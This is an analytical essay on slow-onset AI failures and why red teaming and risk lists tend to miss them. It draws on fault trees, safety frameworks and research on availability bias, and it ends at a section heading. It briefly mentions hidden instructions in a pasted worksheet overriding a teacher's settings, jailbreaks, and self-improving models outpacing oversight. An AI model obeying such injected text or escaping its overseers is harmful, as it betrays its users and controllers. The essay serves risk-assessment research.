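# Slow-onset and long-term failures in AI risk identification and red teaming

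## Slow-onset failures, red teaming and lists of what could go wrong

A slow-onset failure is one whose harm builds up over weeks or longer, so no single session or output shows it. For example, someone may rely on a chatbot a little more each week until she can no longer do the work alone, though each reply may look fine on its own. By contrast, if a chatbot explains how to make a poison, anyone who reads the reply can see the failure. Companies that build AI systems try to find out before release how a system could fail. They start from a list of what could go wrong and mostly test what is on it, so their tests are unlikely to reveal a slow failure that nobody listed.

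### How a list becomes a test

The terms "failure", "failure mode" and "failure cause" come from engineering. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (a standards body), defines failure as loss of the ability to perform as required. A failure mode is how this happens. Electropedia's examples include a valve that does not open and a software timeout that comes too early. A failure cause is the set of circumstances that leads to the failure, and it can originate at any stage from specification to maintenance, according to Electropedia's entry *failure cause* (2024).

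Each entry on a list of risks is a failure mode, or one way for the system to go wrong. An entry can have several causes, which may act at different speeds. "Pupils learn less" could come from wrong explanations on the first day or from months of ready-made answers. The IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the standard for one common way of making such lists, requires failure modes and their effects but leaves causes optional. So a team can list the right failure mode without ever considering a slow cause.

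A fault tree is a diagram that divides one failure into branches of possible causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, describes how the analyst names one undesired event, the "top event", and works backwards to the events that could cause it. Branches join at OR gates, where any one of them is enough to cause the event above, or at AND gates, where all of them must occur. If the top event is "a pupil hands in a wrong answer", one AND gate might join "the assistant gives a wrong answer" and "the pupil does not check it". Some trees also have a catch-all branch, "all other causes", for causes the analyst has not named.

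Stamatelatos and colleagues also caution that a fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst considers realistic, and that it treats every outcome as either success or failure. This suits a burst tank better than a slow decline, where somebody first has to decide how much decline counts as failure. The handbook does have methods for faults that depend on time or sequence, but they only help with faults that someone has already included in the tree.

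Coverage is the share of important failures that a list or test programme includes. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a new AI system, because nobody has the full set of failures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), makes the related point that safety assurance depends on identifying hazards, and that it is currently unclear which hazardous events frontier AI developers should identify.

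Model providers still have to make a list of risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes how, as part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. A provider lists the risks that could stem from its model, decides which are systemic, and adds four that the code specifies (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation). It then writes scenarios for each identified risk and evaluates the model, with red teaming as one possible method. The provider also commits to open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but the purpose of this testing is to understand a risk that the provider has already identified.

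A risk's speed can affect whether it gets onto the list. The Commission's chapter includes "high velocity" among the features that help to make a risk systemic, but it also includes harm that is hard to reverse, which a slow risk can cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) goes further. It gives its closest tracking to capabilities whose risks meet five criteria, and the fifth is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the severe harm immediately or no feasible remedy exists. Read literally, this excludes a slow harm that could still be remedied, however large it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes almost the same criterion from another developer. OpenAI also covers other risks through a second tier of "Research Categories", addresses less severe harms outside the framework, and publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*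 for the EU code. The criteria date from April 2025, and in August 2026 the Free Press Journal reported, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, that OpenAI was rewriting the document.

In red teaming, people or programs probe a system to try to make it fail. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military of the 1960s, which used red teams to model Soviet behaviour. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

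*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes campaigns that can begin with threat modelling, which means working out what the risk is, to whom, and from whom or what. Internal teams generally choose the initial areas to test. OpenAI then recruits outside testers who know those areas, decides which version of the model they will get, and writes their instructions. The testers can add areas, and some campaigns leave them free to explore. They typically document a finding as a prompt with its output, or as a conversation, and neither format can capture a habit that forms over ten weeks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) describes red-team results as a snapshot, taken in scenarios based on the company's own predictions about its model.

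### "Short-term" and "long-term"

People call a failure short-term for at least three reasons. The harm may follow soon after its cause. Someone may notice the harm early, which depends as much on who is watching as on the failure. Or a tester may be able to trigger the cause and see the result within one test session.

Slow causes, late discovery and problems that a single test session can't show often go together, but they don't have to. If an assistant reveals one pupil's address to another, the failure takes a second and a tester could demonstrate it in one session, yet the family might not find out for months. If an exam board changes its syllabus and the assistant keeps teaching the old one, a teacher may notice on the first day, but no session held before the change could have shown the problem. Testers can also speed up some slow causes. A program can send in one afternoon the messages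 that a pupil would write in six weeks, and this works as long as the harm comes from the messages and not from changes in the pupil over that time.

The definition of slow-onset failure is narrower than "any failure discovered late". The leaked address is not a slow-onset failure, because a single output shows it, and neither is a bug that lies dormant for a year and then does all its damage in a minute. A failure that takes weeks to emerge in ordinary use is still slow-onset, even if a test can reproduce it within hours. When a study finds that people list mainly short-term causes, it is worth checking which of the three meanings the researchers used.

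"Long-term" is ambiguous in a different way. It can refer to slow harm that develops after people begin to use a present system, or to speculative risk from a system that has yet to be built. Pupils who gradually lose a skill by relying on an assistant already on sale are an example of slow harm. An example of speculative risk is the higher of the two thresholds that OpenAI set in April 2025 for AI self-improvement. One sign of reaching it would be a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (in about four weeks, for example) and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's worry is that new risks would then emerge too fast for its oversight. That risk lay in the future when OpenAI described it, but it would develop quickly.

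A team that has spent a week on such scenarios may feel that it has dealt with the long term and still have no entry for the pupils. Another team may study dependence among its current users and never ask what its next model will be able to do. The usual headings do little to prevent either oversight. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, sorts risks by impact into groups such as "social cognition and structural risks" and "catastrophic and existential risks", and neither heading shows whether the harm comes from a system in use today or how long it takes to build up. Future risks can also become present ones. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities described a future model in April 2025; by August 2026, the Free Press Journal reported, the company believed that its upcoming system Astra may have reached it.

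### Three forms of drift

The nearest established term in engineering is "gradual failure". IISE's *Quality Assurance & Reliability*, a glossary for industrial engineers, defines it as a failure due to gradual change over time in an item's characteristics, and notes that people may be able to anticipate it through examination or monitoring. A worn bearing is an obvious example. The term only partly fits AI, because the harm can grow while the software stays unchanged.

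Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how a system behaves. It is the closest AI equivalent to mechanical wear, and it comes in three forms. The first occurs within a long conversation or task, where the assistant's later replies may depart from its earlier ones as the preceding text grows. For example, the assistant may follow its original instructions slightly less closely or adopt more of the user's assumptions. The model itself has not changed, so the drift does not carry over to a new conversation.

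Drift across model versions happens because developers keep updating models after release. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the limits of red teaming, because a test before launch can miss or understate risks in the system that people later use. Small changes can also add up to a large one that nobody checks for. If a developer accepts any new version that scores no more than two points below the previous one on a safety test, the score could fall by twenty points over ten updates without a single failed comparison. Comparing every version with the first would reveal the decline, provided the developer had kept the first version's results.

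Some users also change as they use an assistant. They check its work less, delegate more, or bring it problems they used to take to a friend. The combined behaviour of the person and the assistant then changes even if the software does not, and a test of the model alone cannot detect this.

Drift and slow-onset failure only partly overlap. An assistant can drift within two hours, which is too fast to count as slow-onset, and harm can build up over a year even if the assistant's behaviour stays constant.

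### An invented example: the homework assistant

The example is a homework assistant for secondary-school pupils, with a rule that it gives hints and does not do the work. The product, its ten causes of failure and all the times in the table are invented. The middle column gives the time from the start of use until anyone could notice the failure. The last column is based on one red-teamer with two hours, a new account and the version about to go on sale.

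| Failure cause (invented) | Time before anyone could notice | Could a two-hour session reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A pupil gets a whole essay by asking for "a sample" | Minutes | Yes |
| 2. The assistant states a wrong formula with confidence | Minutes | Yes, if the tester knows the subject |
| 3. Hidden instructions in a pasted worksheet override the teacher's settings | Minutes | Yes |
| 4. The assistant responds badly to a message about self-harm | Minutes | Yes |
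| 5. Hints turn into full answers as one conversation grows long | Two hours of continuous chat | Perhaps, if the tester stays in one conversation |
| 6. The exam board changes the syllabus and the assistant teaches the old one | Eight months, then at once | No |
| 7. The assistant remembers a pupil's early mistakes and keeps the exercises too easy | Six weeks | No |
| 8. Monthly updates each make the praise for weak work slightly warmer | Five months | No |
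| 9. Pupils stop trying a problem before they ask | Ten weeks, at the first test without the assistant | No |
| 10. Teachers come to trust the assistant's feedback and read fewer essays themselves | Two school terms | No |

The session could reveal four of the ten causes, or five with some patience. These proportions don't apply to real products, because the list is invented and could have had two slow causes or nine. The example can still show why the session misses the remaining causes. Only causes 7 to 10 are slow-onset failures. Cause 6 appears late but suddenly, and cause 5 is drift that happens quickly.

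More testing hours would help with some of these causes more than others. Exposure time is how long a system is used or tested before anyone judges its behaviour. A tester can simulate this time for cause 7 by loading an account with six weeks of made-up history, and the too-easy exercises appear within minutes. For cause 8, testers need old versions to compare with the new one. For causes 9 and 10, they need real pupils and teachers for months. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, an appropriate period to design, run and analyse most evaluations. Even if testers spent all four weeks watching one class, they would finish before any of the last four causes showed.

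Monitoring after release could make up for some of this. The Commission's chapter suggests methods including user feedback, incident forms and bug bounties. But a pupil who has stopped practising has no incident to report and may well like the product. The chapter also suggests supporting outside research into a model's effects, which looks more promising for causes 9 and 10.

But people will build an account with six weeks of false history, or recruit a class for a term, only if they have already thought of the cause that this would expose. There is some reason to doubt that they will think of it. In a 1988 experiment by Dubé-Rioux and Russo, managers who added causes to an incomplete list added mostly short-term ones. Applying that result to AI red-teamers is an inference, since the experiment studied managers. We therefore need evidence on whether people listing what could go wrong with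 a system omit slow causes more often than quick ones and, if they do, whether a prompt that asks for slow causes leads people to include them.

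## Theories of why fast, familiar causes come to mind first

A risk assessment can leave out a slow cause because nobody thinks of it, or because someone thinks of it but judges it too unlikely to pursue. Psychologists have theories about both, but they developed them to explain memory and judgement in general, so any prediction drawn from them about slow AI failures is an inference.

### Ease of recall as a guide to frequency

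Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often estimate how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone estimating the local divorce rate, for instance, may think of divorces among people she knows. She doesn't have to recall them all, because a sense of how easily she could is enough. This availability heuristic usually works reasonably well, since common things tend to be easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall.

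In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. It is easier to search memory for words that begin with K than for words with K in the middle. In a related version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

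In another experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of them famous people of one sex and 20 of them less famous people of the other. When the researchers asked 99 listeners which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous ones. Other listeners wrote down the names they could recall, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems too unusual for examples to help, people judge its likelihood by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it. They expected people to prefer simple stories, in which most things stay constant, and thought that one compelling story could make it harder to think of others. This part of the paper is mostly speculation, though they cite Kates's work on flood plains, where managers seemed to worry only about losses as large as those from recent floods.

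Slow causes are probably harder to bring to mind in both ways. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison leaves a transcript that people can share and remember, but there is no such moment when a pupil gradually stops practising. The pupil's story is also more complicated, because several things may have to change together (the pupil tries less, the assistant praises more, the teacher reads fewer essays). If slow causes are hard to recall, a team that has left them out may also take that difficulty as a sign that they are rare.

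### Dramatic deaths and quiet ones

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for such errors in people's beliefs about causes of death, which can be checked against official statistics. In one experiment, 74 people recruited through an advertisement in a University of Oregon campus newspaper estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. For scale, the researchers gave 40 people the true annual death toll from motor vehicle accidents (50,000) and gave the rest the true toll from electrocution (1,000). They then dropped four people who gave extreme answers.

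People in both groups overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. This makes the raw errors hard to compare, so Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to the general tendency and measured how far the estimate for each cause was from it. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that people estimated a cause higher than the curve predicts for its frequency. The estimates are geometric means from the motor vehicle group. The last column gives the deaths that a local daily paper reported on 184 days in 1975.

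| Cause | Deaths a year, from official rates | Average estimate | Ratio to the curve | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.77 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 | 12 |
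| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 1.70 | 25 |

People thought that floods killed slightly more Americans than asthma, when asthma killed about nine times as many. They estimated that deaths from homicide were not far below deaths from stroke, when stroke killed eleven times as many.

The newspaper followed a similar pattern. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common, and it never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes on the researchers' full list. The number of deaths it reported from a cause predicted that cause's distance from the curve better than any of the other seven characteristics that Lichtenstein and colleagues measured. This is only a correlation, and editors may choose the deaths that people already find striking.

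Lichtenstein and colleagues describe most of the causes below the curve as undramatic "quiet killers". People seem to overestimate causes that are dramatic and widely reported, rather than those that are sudden. In the table, they gave a low estimate for lightning, which kills instantly, and a high one for cancer, which usually takes months or years. Red-teamers should therefore underestimate slow AI failures to the extent that these are dull and unreported, as many probably are. If newspapers spent a year covering pupils who could no longer write without a chatbot, availability would predict that red-teamers would think of this failure easily, and perhaps overestimate it.

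Telling people about the bias did not help. In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues showed people 19 pairs of causes that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked for better ones. They warned 29 of the people about the influence of publicity and memorable events, but not the other 27. On average, 53.8% of the answers improved with the warning and 52.4% without it. So I would not expect adding "remember the quiet failures" to a red team's instructions to help much. The researchers did note a more promising result, that people who first had to work hard to produce specific examples showed somewhat less availability bias.

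These participants judged causes that the researchers had already listed. The study therefore shows how people weigh causes, but not which ones they would have thought of unaided.

### How a partial list can block the rest

People who list risks often start from somebody else's list. OpenAI's outside testers, for example, usually start with areas its staff have chosen. Seeing a few examples can make other risks harder to think of.

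In *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets*, Roediger had people study lists of words grouped by category, then gave them the category names as reminders and, in some cases, a few of the words as well. People who saw some of the words recalled fewer of the remaining ones, an effect psychologists call part-set or part-list cueing. Roediger's explanation is that seeing an item strengthens its link to the category, which makes the category's other items less accessible. Someone who has just read "apple, pear, plum" may keep coming back to those three when trying to think of more fruit.

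*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, a 2018 review, calls the impairment well established but also discusses conditions in which cues help. Most of the experiments used words that people had studied a few minutes earlier. Results are more mixed when people draw on general knowledge, such as the names of celebrities or US states, which is closer to what a red-teamer does.

Part-set cueing predicts that a risk-list template with a few entries will make further causes harder to recall. It is less clear whether slow causes would be affected most. If people keep all the causes in one mental category, "ways the assistant could fail", then fast examples should make every other cause harder to recall, and slow causes that were already hard to recall may never come to mind. But if people treat "bad replies" and "effects on pupils" as separate categories, Roediger's account implies that examples of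 bad replies would mainly block other bad replies, and the template might not affect recall of slow causes. I don't know which is closer to how red-teamers think, and testing this would require an experiment that varies the examples.

### Imagining the future through typical cases

Risk lists are about the future, which people seem to imagine in a more standard form than they remember the past. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012) argue in *Prototypical prospection* that this is because memories of real events include odd details, whereas people imagining an event rely more on a prototype, their idea of the typical case. For example, someone may imagine a future tropical holiday with palm trees and sand, but remember that somebody got locked out on a balcony during a past one.

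In one study, 56 students imagined three encounters with homeless people, either in the past year or in the next. Those who imagined the future rated the three people as more similar to each other (4.38 against 3.64 on a seven-point scale) and more like the average homeless person. In a second experiment, 73 people online did the same with three pizza orders, and again rated the future orders as more similar to each other. They also rated the future orders as closer to the typical order, but that difference was not statistically significant.

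Those participants rated their own imaginings, so Kane and colleagues then ran a less subjective test. They asked 38 students to draw a tropical holiday they had taken a year ago or would take in a year. Another 21 people, who didn't know about this difference, compared the drawings in pairs and on average picked the future holiday as more typical 59% of the time. The paper reports an implausibly large t of 25.33 for the comparison with 50%, which looks like the result of a comparison with zero. The published mean and standard deviation give a t of about 3.8, which is still significant.

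If a red-teamer thinks of a typical AI failure as one bad reply to one clever prompt, the failures she imagines may be variations on that. She would list slow causes only if she already considered them typical. Someone who maintains an assistant with a long memory may well think of drift as the typical failure, and the theory would then predict plenty of drift on that person's list.

People may also describe future failures too abstractly to test. In an experiment by Kane and colleagues, 76 students chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of 25 actions, such as "writing things down" or "getting organized" for "making a list". Students chose the abstract description for 73% of future actions and 62% of past ones. A team might similarly list "pupils become dependent" as a slow failure without describing how it happens, so a tester would not know what to measure.

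All these effects are modest, and the events were ordinary ones that most participants had experienced. Red-teamers often have to imagine a product nobody has used yet, which might make them rely on prototypes even more, but Kane and colleagues did not test this.

### How much weight "all other causes" gets

A fault tree with a catch-all branch does, in a sense, include the slow causes that nobody named. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a reason to expect that people will give this branch too little weight. In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true, and not B, is

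P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that A consists of two separate possibilities, A1 and A2. The theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

The first inequality means that a description which names the parts has at least as much support as one which doesn't, because naming possibilities can remind people of them or make them more prominent. The second means that support can rise further when people evaluate each part separately.

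For example, suppose a fault tree for "pupils learn less" has named branches, all of them fast causes, with a total support of 9, and a catch-all branch, "all other causes", with a support of 1. People should then judge the probability that the real cause lies in the catch-all branch to be 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. An analyst then replaces that branch with three: "pupils stop trying before they ask", "exercises stay too easy" and a new, smaller "all other causes". If people judge these separately and each has a support of 1, their combined judged probability rises to 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, even though the assistant and the pupils have not changed.

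The level of detail in the rest of the tree matters too. If the analyst also split the fast branches into more detail, and this tripled their support to 27, the probability would fall back to 3/(27 + 3), or 10%. So a list with eight kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) and one line for "long-term effects" should make long-term effects look unlikely.

None of this shows that 25% is closer to the truth than 10%. Naming an imaginary cause could also raise its estimated probability, and a team could come to worry about something that never happens. Tversky and Koehler also found that the sum of people's judgements of the parts exceeds their judgement of the whole by less when they estimate frequencies, so it may help to ask "in how many schools out of 100 would this happen?" instead of asking for a probability.

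The formula is probably too simple, because it implies that the judged probabilities of two alternatives always add up to 1. Anyone who gives the catch-all branch 10% would have to give the named branches 90%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments in which such pairs added up to more than 1 in some cases and less in others. The paper suggests that people treat the possibility they are judging differently from its alternative. If so, people's answers to "how likely is it that the cause is missing from this tree?" and "how likely is it that the cause is on it?" could fail to add up to 1.

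### A recall model

Support theory concerns how much weight people give a description. A simple model of recall can show how people might fail to describe slow causes at all. The model is only an illustration, and I chose its weights for easy arithmetic.

Suppose a red-teamer knows ten causes of failure, five fast and five slow. Each fast cause has a weight of 4 and each slow cause a weight of 1. She recalls them one at a time, without repeats, with probabilities proportional to the remaining weights. The fast causes have 20 of the total weight of 25, so the first cause she recalls has an 80% chance of being fast. If it is fast, the second has a 76% chance (16/21) of being fast. If it is slow, the second has an 83% chance (20/24) of being fast. Continuing this calculation through every possible order gives the following averages.

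| Causes recalled | Expected number of slow causes | Expected number if all weights were equal | Chance of no slow cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 5 | 1.34 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 8 | 3.15 | 4 | 0% |

In this model, a person knows as many slow causes as fast ones, but the first five she lists are nearly three-quarters fast on average. The chance that a recalled cause is slow rises from 20% for the first to 36% for the fifth and 75% for the eighth, because by then she has used up most of the fast ones. People may stop when new ideas become hard to find, which in this model is just as slow causes become more common. A deadline or a short session could have the same effect.

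Asking one person for more causes can turn up more slow ones than asking a second person who thinks like the first. Two people with the same weights who each recall five causes independently will list an average of 2.3 different slow causes between them, while one person who recalls eight will list an average of 3.15. But if the second person is a teacher with the weights reversed, so that slow causes come to mind more easily, the pair will list about four of the five slow causes.

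So far, the red-teamer has known all ten causes. But nobody on the team may have heard of one of the slow ones, for example that an assistant which remembers a pupil's early mistakes can keep the exercises too easy for weeks. That cause then has a weight of zero, so she won't recall it among her first eight, and if she continues she will run out after nine. To find it, the team needs someone who has seen it happen, or data from pupils who have used such an assistant.

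The model leaves out reasoning. Somebody who knows that the assistant stores mistakes might work out the consequence without having seen it. There is therefore a middle group of causes that nobody on the team knows but somebody could derive from what they do know.

A finished list doesn't show whether the person who wrote it knew about a missing cause but didn't think of it, or never knew about it. Asking her afterwards whether she knew the cause is not very reliable, since many things seem obvious once somebody has said them. It might be better to give her a partial hint, such as "think about what the assistant remembers", and see whether she can name the cause. If she can't, more time with the list is unlikely to help. If she can, the hint alone won't show whether she recalled the cause or worked it out on the spot.

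## Experiments on failure lists with missing causes

People can't easily report which causes they have failed to think of, but researchers can test for this indirectly. Researchers write a full list of causes for a failure, show one group a version with some causes left out, and check whether that group allows for the missing causes.

### A car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used the failure "a car fails to start" to test how much the shape of a fault tree affects people's estimates. They varied three aspects of the tree, including whether some branches were missing. Engineers also draw fault trees for new technologies with few past accidents to count, so somebody has to judge which branches to include.

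The full tree had seven main branches: a battery without enough charge, a faulty starting system, a faulty ignition system, a faulty fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and a catch-all branch for other problems. One group of experienced mechanics saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

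Shortening the diagram doesn't change why cars break down, so the second group should have added to the catch-all branch every case that the first group gave to the three missing branches. To use invented numbers, if the first group gave those three branches 36 cases and the catch-all branch 6, the second group should have given the catch-all branch 42.

The mechanics' catch-all branch grew by only about half as much as it should have. In this example, it would go from 6 to 24 instead of 42. The other 18 cases would go to the branches still listed, because the estimates have to add up to 100. An incomplete tree can therefore make the listed causes look more common than they would on a full one. Students, who knew less about cars, fell much further short than the mechanics.

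Someone who knew nothing about cars would still move a few cases to the catch-all branch when the list was shortened. If she divided the 100 cases evenly, each branch would get about 14 on a list of seven and 25 on a list of four. Her catch-all branch would grow by 11, about a quarter of the 43 it should grow by. The mechanics did better than that, so they probably thought of some of the missing causes.

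The experiment compares one group of mechanics' answers with another's, not with a count of real breakdowns, so the difference between the groups doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Support theory claims that naming a possibility can make it seem more likely, so the full tree could be the misleading one. For example, mechanics who saw "vandalism" on the page may have assigned it too many cases.

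### Managers and a list of twelve causes

In their 1988 experiment, *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, Dubé-Rioux and Russo removed six of the twelve causes from a branch of a business fault tree and asked managers in the hospitality industry for probability estimates. If the managers had been properly aware of the major causes, all the probability of the missing six should have gone to "all other". Very little did, according to a note in Russo and Schoemaker's MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Managing Overconfidence*, though the note gives no figure.

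Dubé-Rioux and Russo then found that managers corrected the underestimate when they added their own causes to the list, but most of these causes were short-term.

This seems to be the only one of these experiments that sorted causes by time, so its second finding matters a lot for slow AI failures. There are at least three possible explanations for it. Slow causes may be harder to recall, as availability would predict. The managers may never have learned about them, perhaps because people in that trade seldom trace a bad year back to something that began long before. Or most causes of business failure may really be short-term, in which case managers who drew on their knowledge without bias would also add mostly short-term causes.

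The six removed causes can help show whether managers overlooked slow ones. If three were slow, and managers recovered most of the fast causes but few of the slow ones, they missed slow causes that the researchers considered important enough to list. If all six were fast, the managers' additions would be much weaker evidence about slow causes. The six causes left on the page may also have suggested to managers what sort of cause to add.

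Dubé-Rioux and Russo found that results did not differ by the managers' culture, education or experience. Taken alone, this suggests that a company can't solve the problem by giving the list to its most senior staff. Other evidence on expertise is more encouraging. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject of a shortened fault tree were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still moved too little to the catch-all branch. The comparison of mechanics with students points the same way.

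These findings may be compatible. The managers all worked in the industry they were judging, so even the least experienced probably knew a good deal about it, whereas a student may know almost nothing about ignition systems. Knowledge could help a lot at first and then make little difference. Years of experience may also be a poor measure of knowledge. For example, a red-teamer may have tested software for ten years without ever watching a pupil use an assistant over a school term.

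### Why a corrected estimate can still leave out the slow causes

List extension can correct the probability people assign to unlisted causes without leading them to name the slow ones. The homework assistant example uses invented numbers to show how this could happen.

Suppose that pupils learn less in 100 schools after the assistant arrives, and a group of teachers sees a full list of twelve possible causes. They attribute 45 schools to the first six causes, 45 to the other six, and 10 to "all other causes". A researcher then removes the second six, of which three are fast (15 schools) and three are slow (30 schools). Anyone who sees the shortened list should attribute 55 schools (45 + 10) to "all other causes".

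Three teams get the shortened list. The first makes its estimates without adding anything. Team A and Team B add causes before they estimate.

| | No additions | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools given to the six listed causes | 80 | 45 | 70 |
| Schools given to added fast causes | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Schools given to added slow causes | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Schools left in "all other causes" | 20 | 10 | 12 |
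| Total for causes missing from the shortened list | 20 | 55 | 30 |
| Removed slow causes named, out of three | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Team A's corrected estimate is exactly right, while Team B's is still 25 schools too low. But Team B has written down two slow causes, including exercises that stay too easy, so someone can now design tests for them. Team A will spend its extra time on more fast causes.

Team A's list would also look complete. It leaves only 10 schools under "all other causes", the same number as the teachers who saw the full list, but it includes none of the slow causes that those teachers blamed for 30 schools. The team that added nothing left 20 schools unexplained. Extending a list could therefore make a team more confident in it even when it still has no slow causes.

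People could get the total right while naming the wrong causes just by spreading their estimates evenly. The full list has thirteen entries, counting "all other causes". Seven of them are the catch-all and the six causes missing from the shortened list, so an even spread gives them 54%. The shortened list has seven entries, so the catch-all gets one-seventh, or 14%. If someone adds any six causes to the shortened list, seven of the thirteen entries again lie outside the original six, and an even spread gives them 54%. The added causes could all be kinds of jailbreak, or even causes that never occur.

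The managers may have remembered the right causes, or they may simply have made the list longer. The corrected estimate would be the same either way. To tell which happened, researchers have to compare the causes people add with the causes removed from the list.

The correction still has some use. A team that believes its listed causes explain 45 failures in 100, rather than 80, has good reason to spend more time looking for unlisted causes, although the correction doesn't help it decide where to look.

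### Forgotten causes and misfiled causes

A mechanic could remember a cause that is missing from the list but count it under another branch instead of the catch-all. Suppose the battery branch is gone and he thinks of a flat battery. A flat battery stops the starter from turning, so he may count it under "faulty starting system", in effect redefining that branch to include batteries. A shortfall in the catch-all branch could therefore come from this redefinition rather than from forgetting.

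Alternatively, people may trust whoever drew the tree and assume that a sensible engineer would have listed all the important causes, so any others must be rare. If so, it is reasonable for them to give the catch-all branch a low estimate, even though the tree is misleading.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested these explanations against each other. To test trust, they varied how credible the cover story was. They also separately observed two steps that an ordinary estimate combines. How people generate causes shows what comes to mind, and how they sort causes into categories shows whether a cause ends up in the expected branch.

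An invented example shows why it helps to separate forgetting from misfiling. Suppose the catch-all branch should gain 40 cases but gains only 15, a shortfall of 25. If the causes people generate account for 24 of the 40 cases, forgetting explains 16 of the shortfall. If they then sort causes that account for 9 of those 24 cases into branches still shown, misfiling explains the other 9.

Russo and Kolzow concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates. Ambiguity added to the problem where designers couldn't remove it from a tree's causes or categories. People had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but the researchers could trace none of the underestimate to credibility.

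So category redefinition is a real effect, but it doesn't account for all of the forgetting. Russo and Kolzow's result on credibility also gives little reason to expect that telling people the list is a rough draft would help much. This would help if people gave the catch-all branch too little probability because they trusted the list. However, a warning from a manager they know may affect people more than a cover story in an experiment.

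Listing a slow-onset cause under the wrong heading may do an AI team as much damage as leaving it out. Suppose someone realises that monthly updates are making the assistant's praise for weak work warmer, and enters this under "inaccurate feedback". That heading doesn't show that the problem develops over several updates, so a tester will probably submit one weak essay to the current version and check the reply. If the praise is only slightly too warm, the test will pass. A column for how long each cause takes to show would make this mistake less likely.

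### From cars and hotels to AI systems

Nobody seems to have repeated the 1988 experiment with AI red-teamers, whose work differs from the existing experiments in ways that could make the problem better or worse.

Mechanics have seen many cars that wouldn't start, and hospitality managers have seen businesses do badly, but red-teamers often test a product that nobody has used for longer than a few weeks. They probably have fewer slow causes to recall than the managers had, because they have had fewer chances to learn any. A memory prompt would therefore help them less.

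The method can't measure ignorance of causes that nobody has thought of. Researchers write the full tree before they remove anything, so every missing cause is one that somebody already knew. If a new assistant can fail in a way that no one has foreseen, that cause is absent from both the full tree and the shortened one, and the experiment doesn't count it as missing. For AI systems, the causes that nobody has listed could be the larger part of the problem.

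The people in these experiments also gave their estimates alone, while a red team can pool its ideas. But MIT Sloan Management Review's article points out that groups do not always make better decisions than individuals, and that their advantage seems to depend on whether members voice their disagreements. If the security specialists do most of the talking, a slow-acting cause that a former teacher has noticed may never reach the list.

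Finally, a red team's job is usually to choose what to test, not to divide 100 failures among branches. Red-teamers may test a slow cause they consider unlikely because the harm would be serious, or skip one they consider likely because the test would take a term. In a more realistic experiment, researchers would take a list of an assistant's known failures, remove several fast and several slow ones, and ask red-teamers to extend the list and choose their tests. The researchers would then count how many of the removed slow failures each person named, and how many of those they tested long enough for the failure to appear.

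## Experiments on prompts that lengthen or reshape a list

The hospitality managers in the 1988 experiment added mostly short-term causes when they extended a list. A different request might bring out slower ones, such as asking a team to imagine that its product has already failed, go through the list one heading at a time, or think about the product's second year. Researchers have tested some prompts of this kind, but they have mainly counted people's reasons or measured their confidence afterwards. None of the experiments below seems to have counted slow causes.

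### The premortem and its 30%

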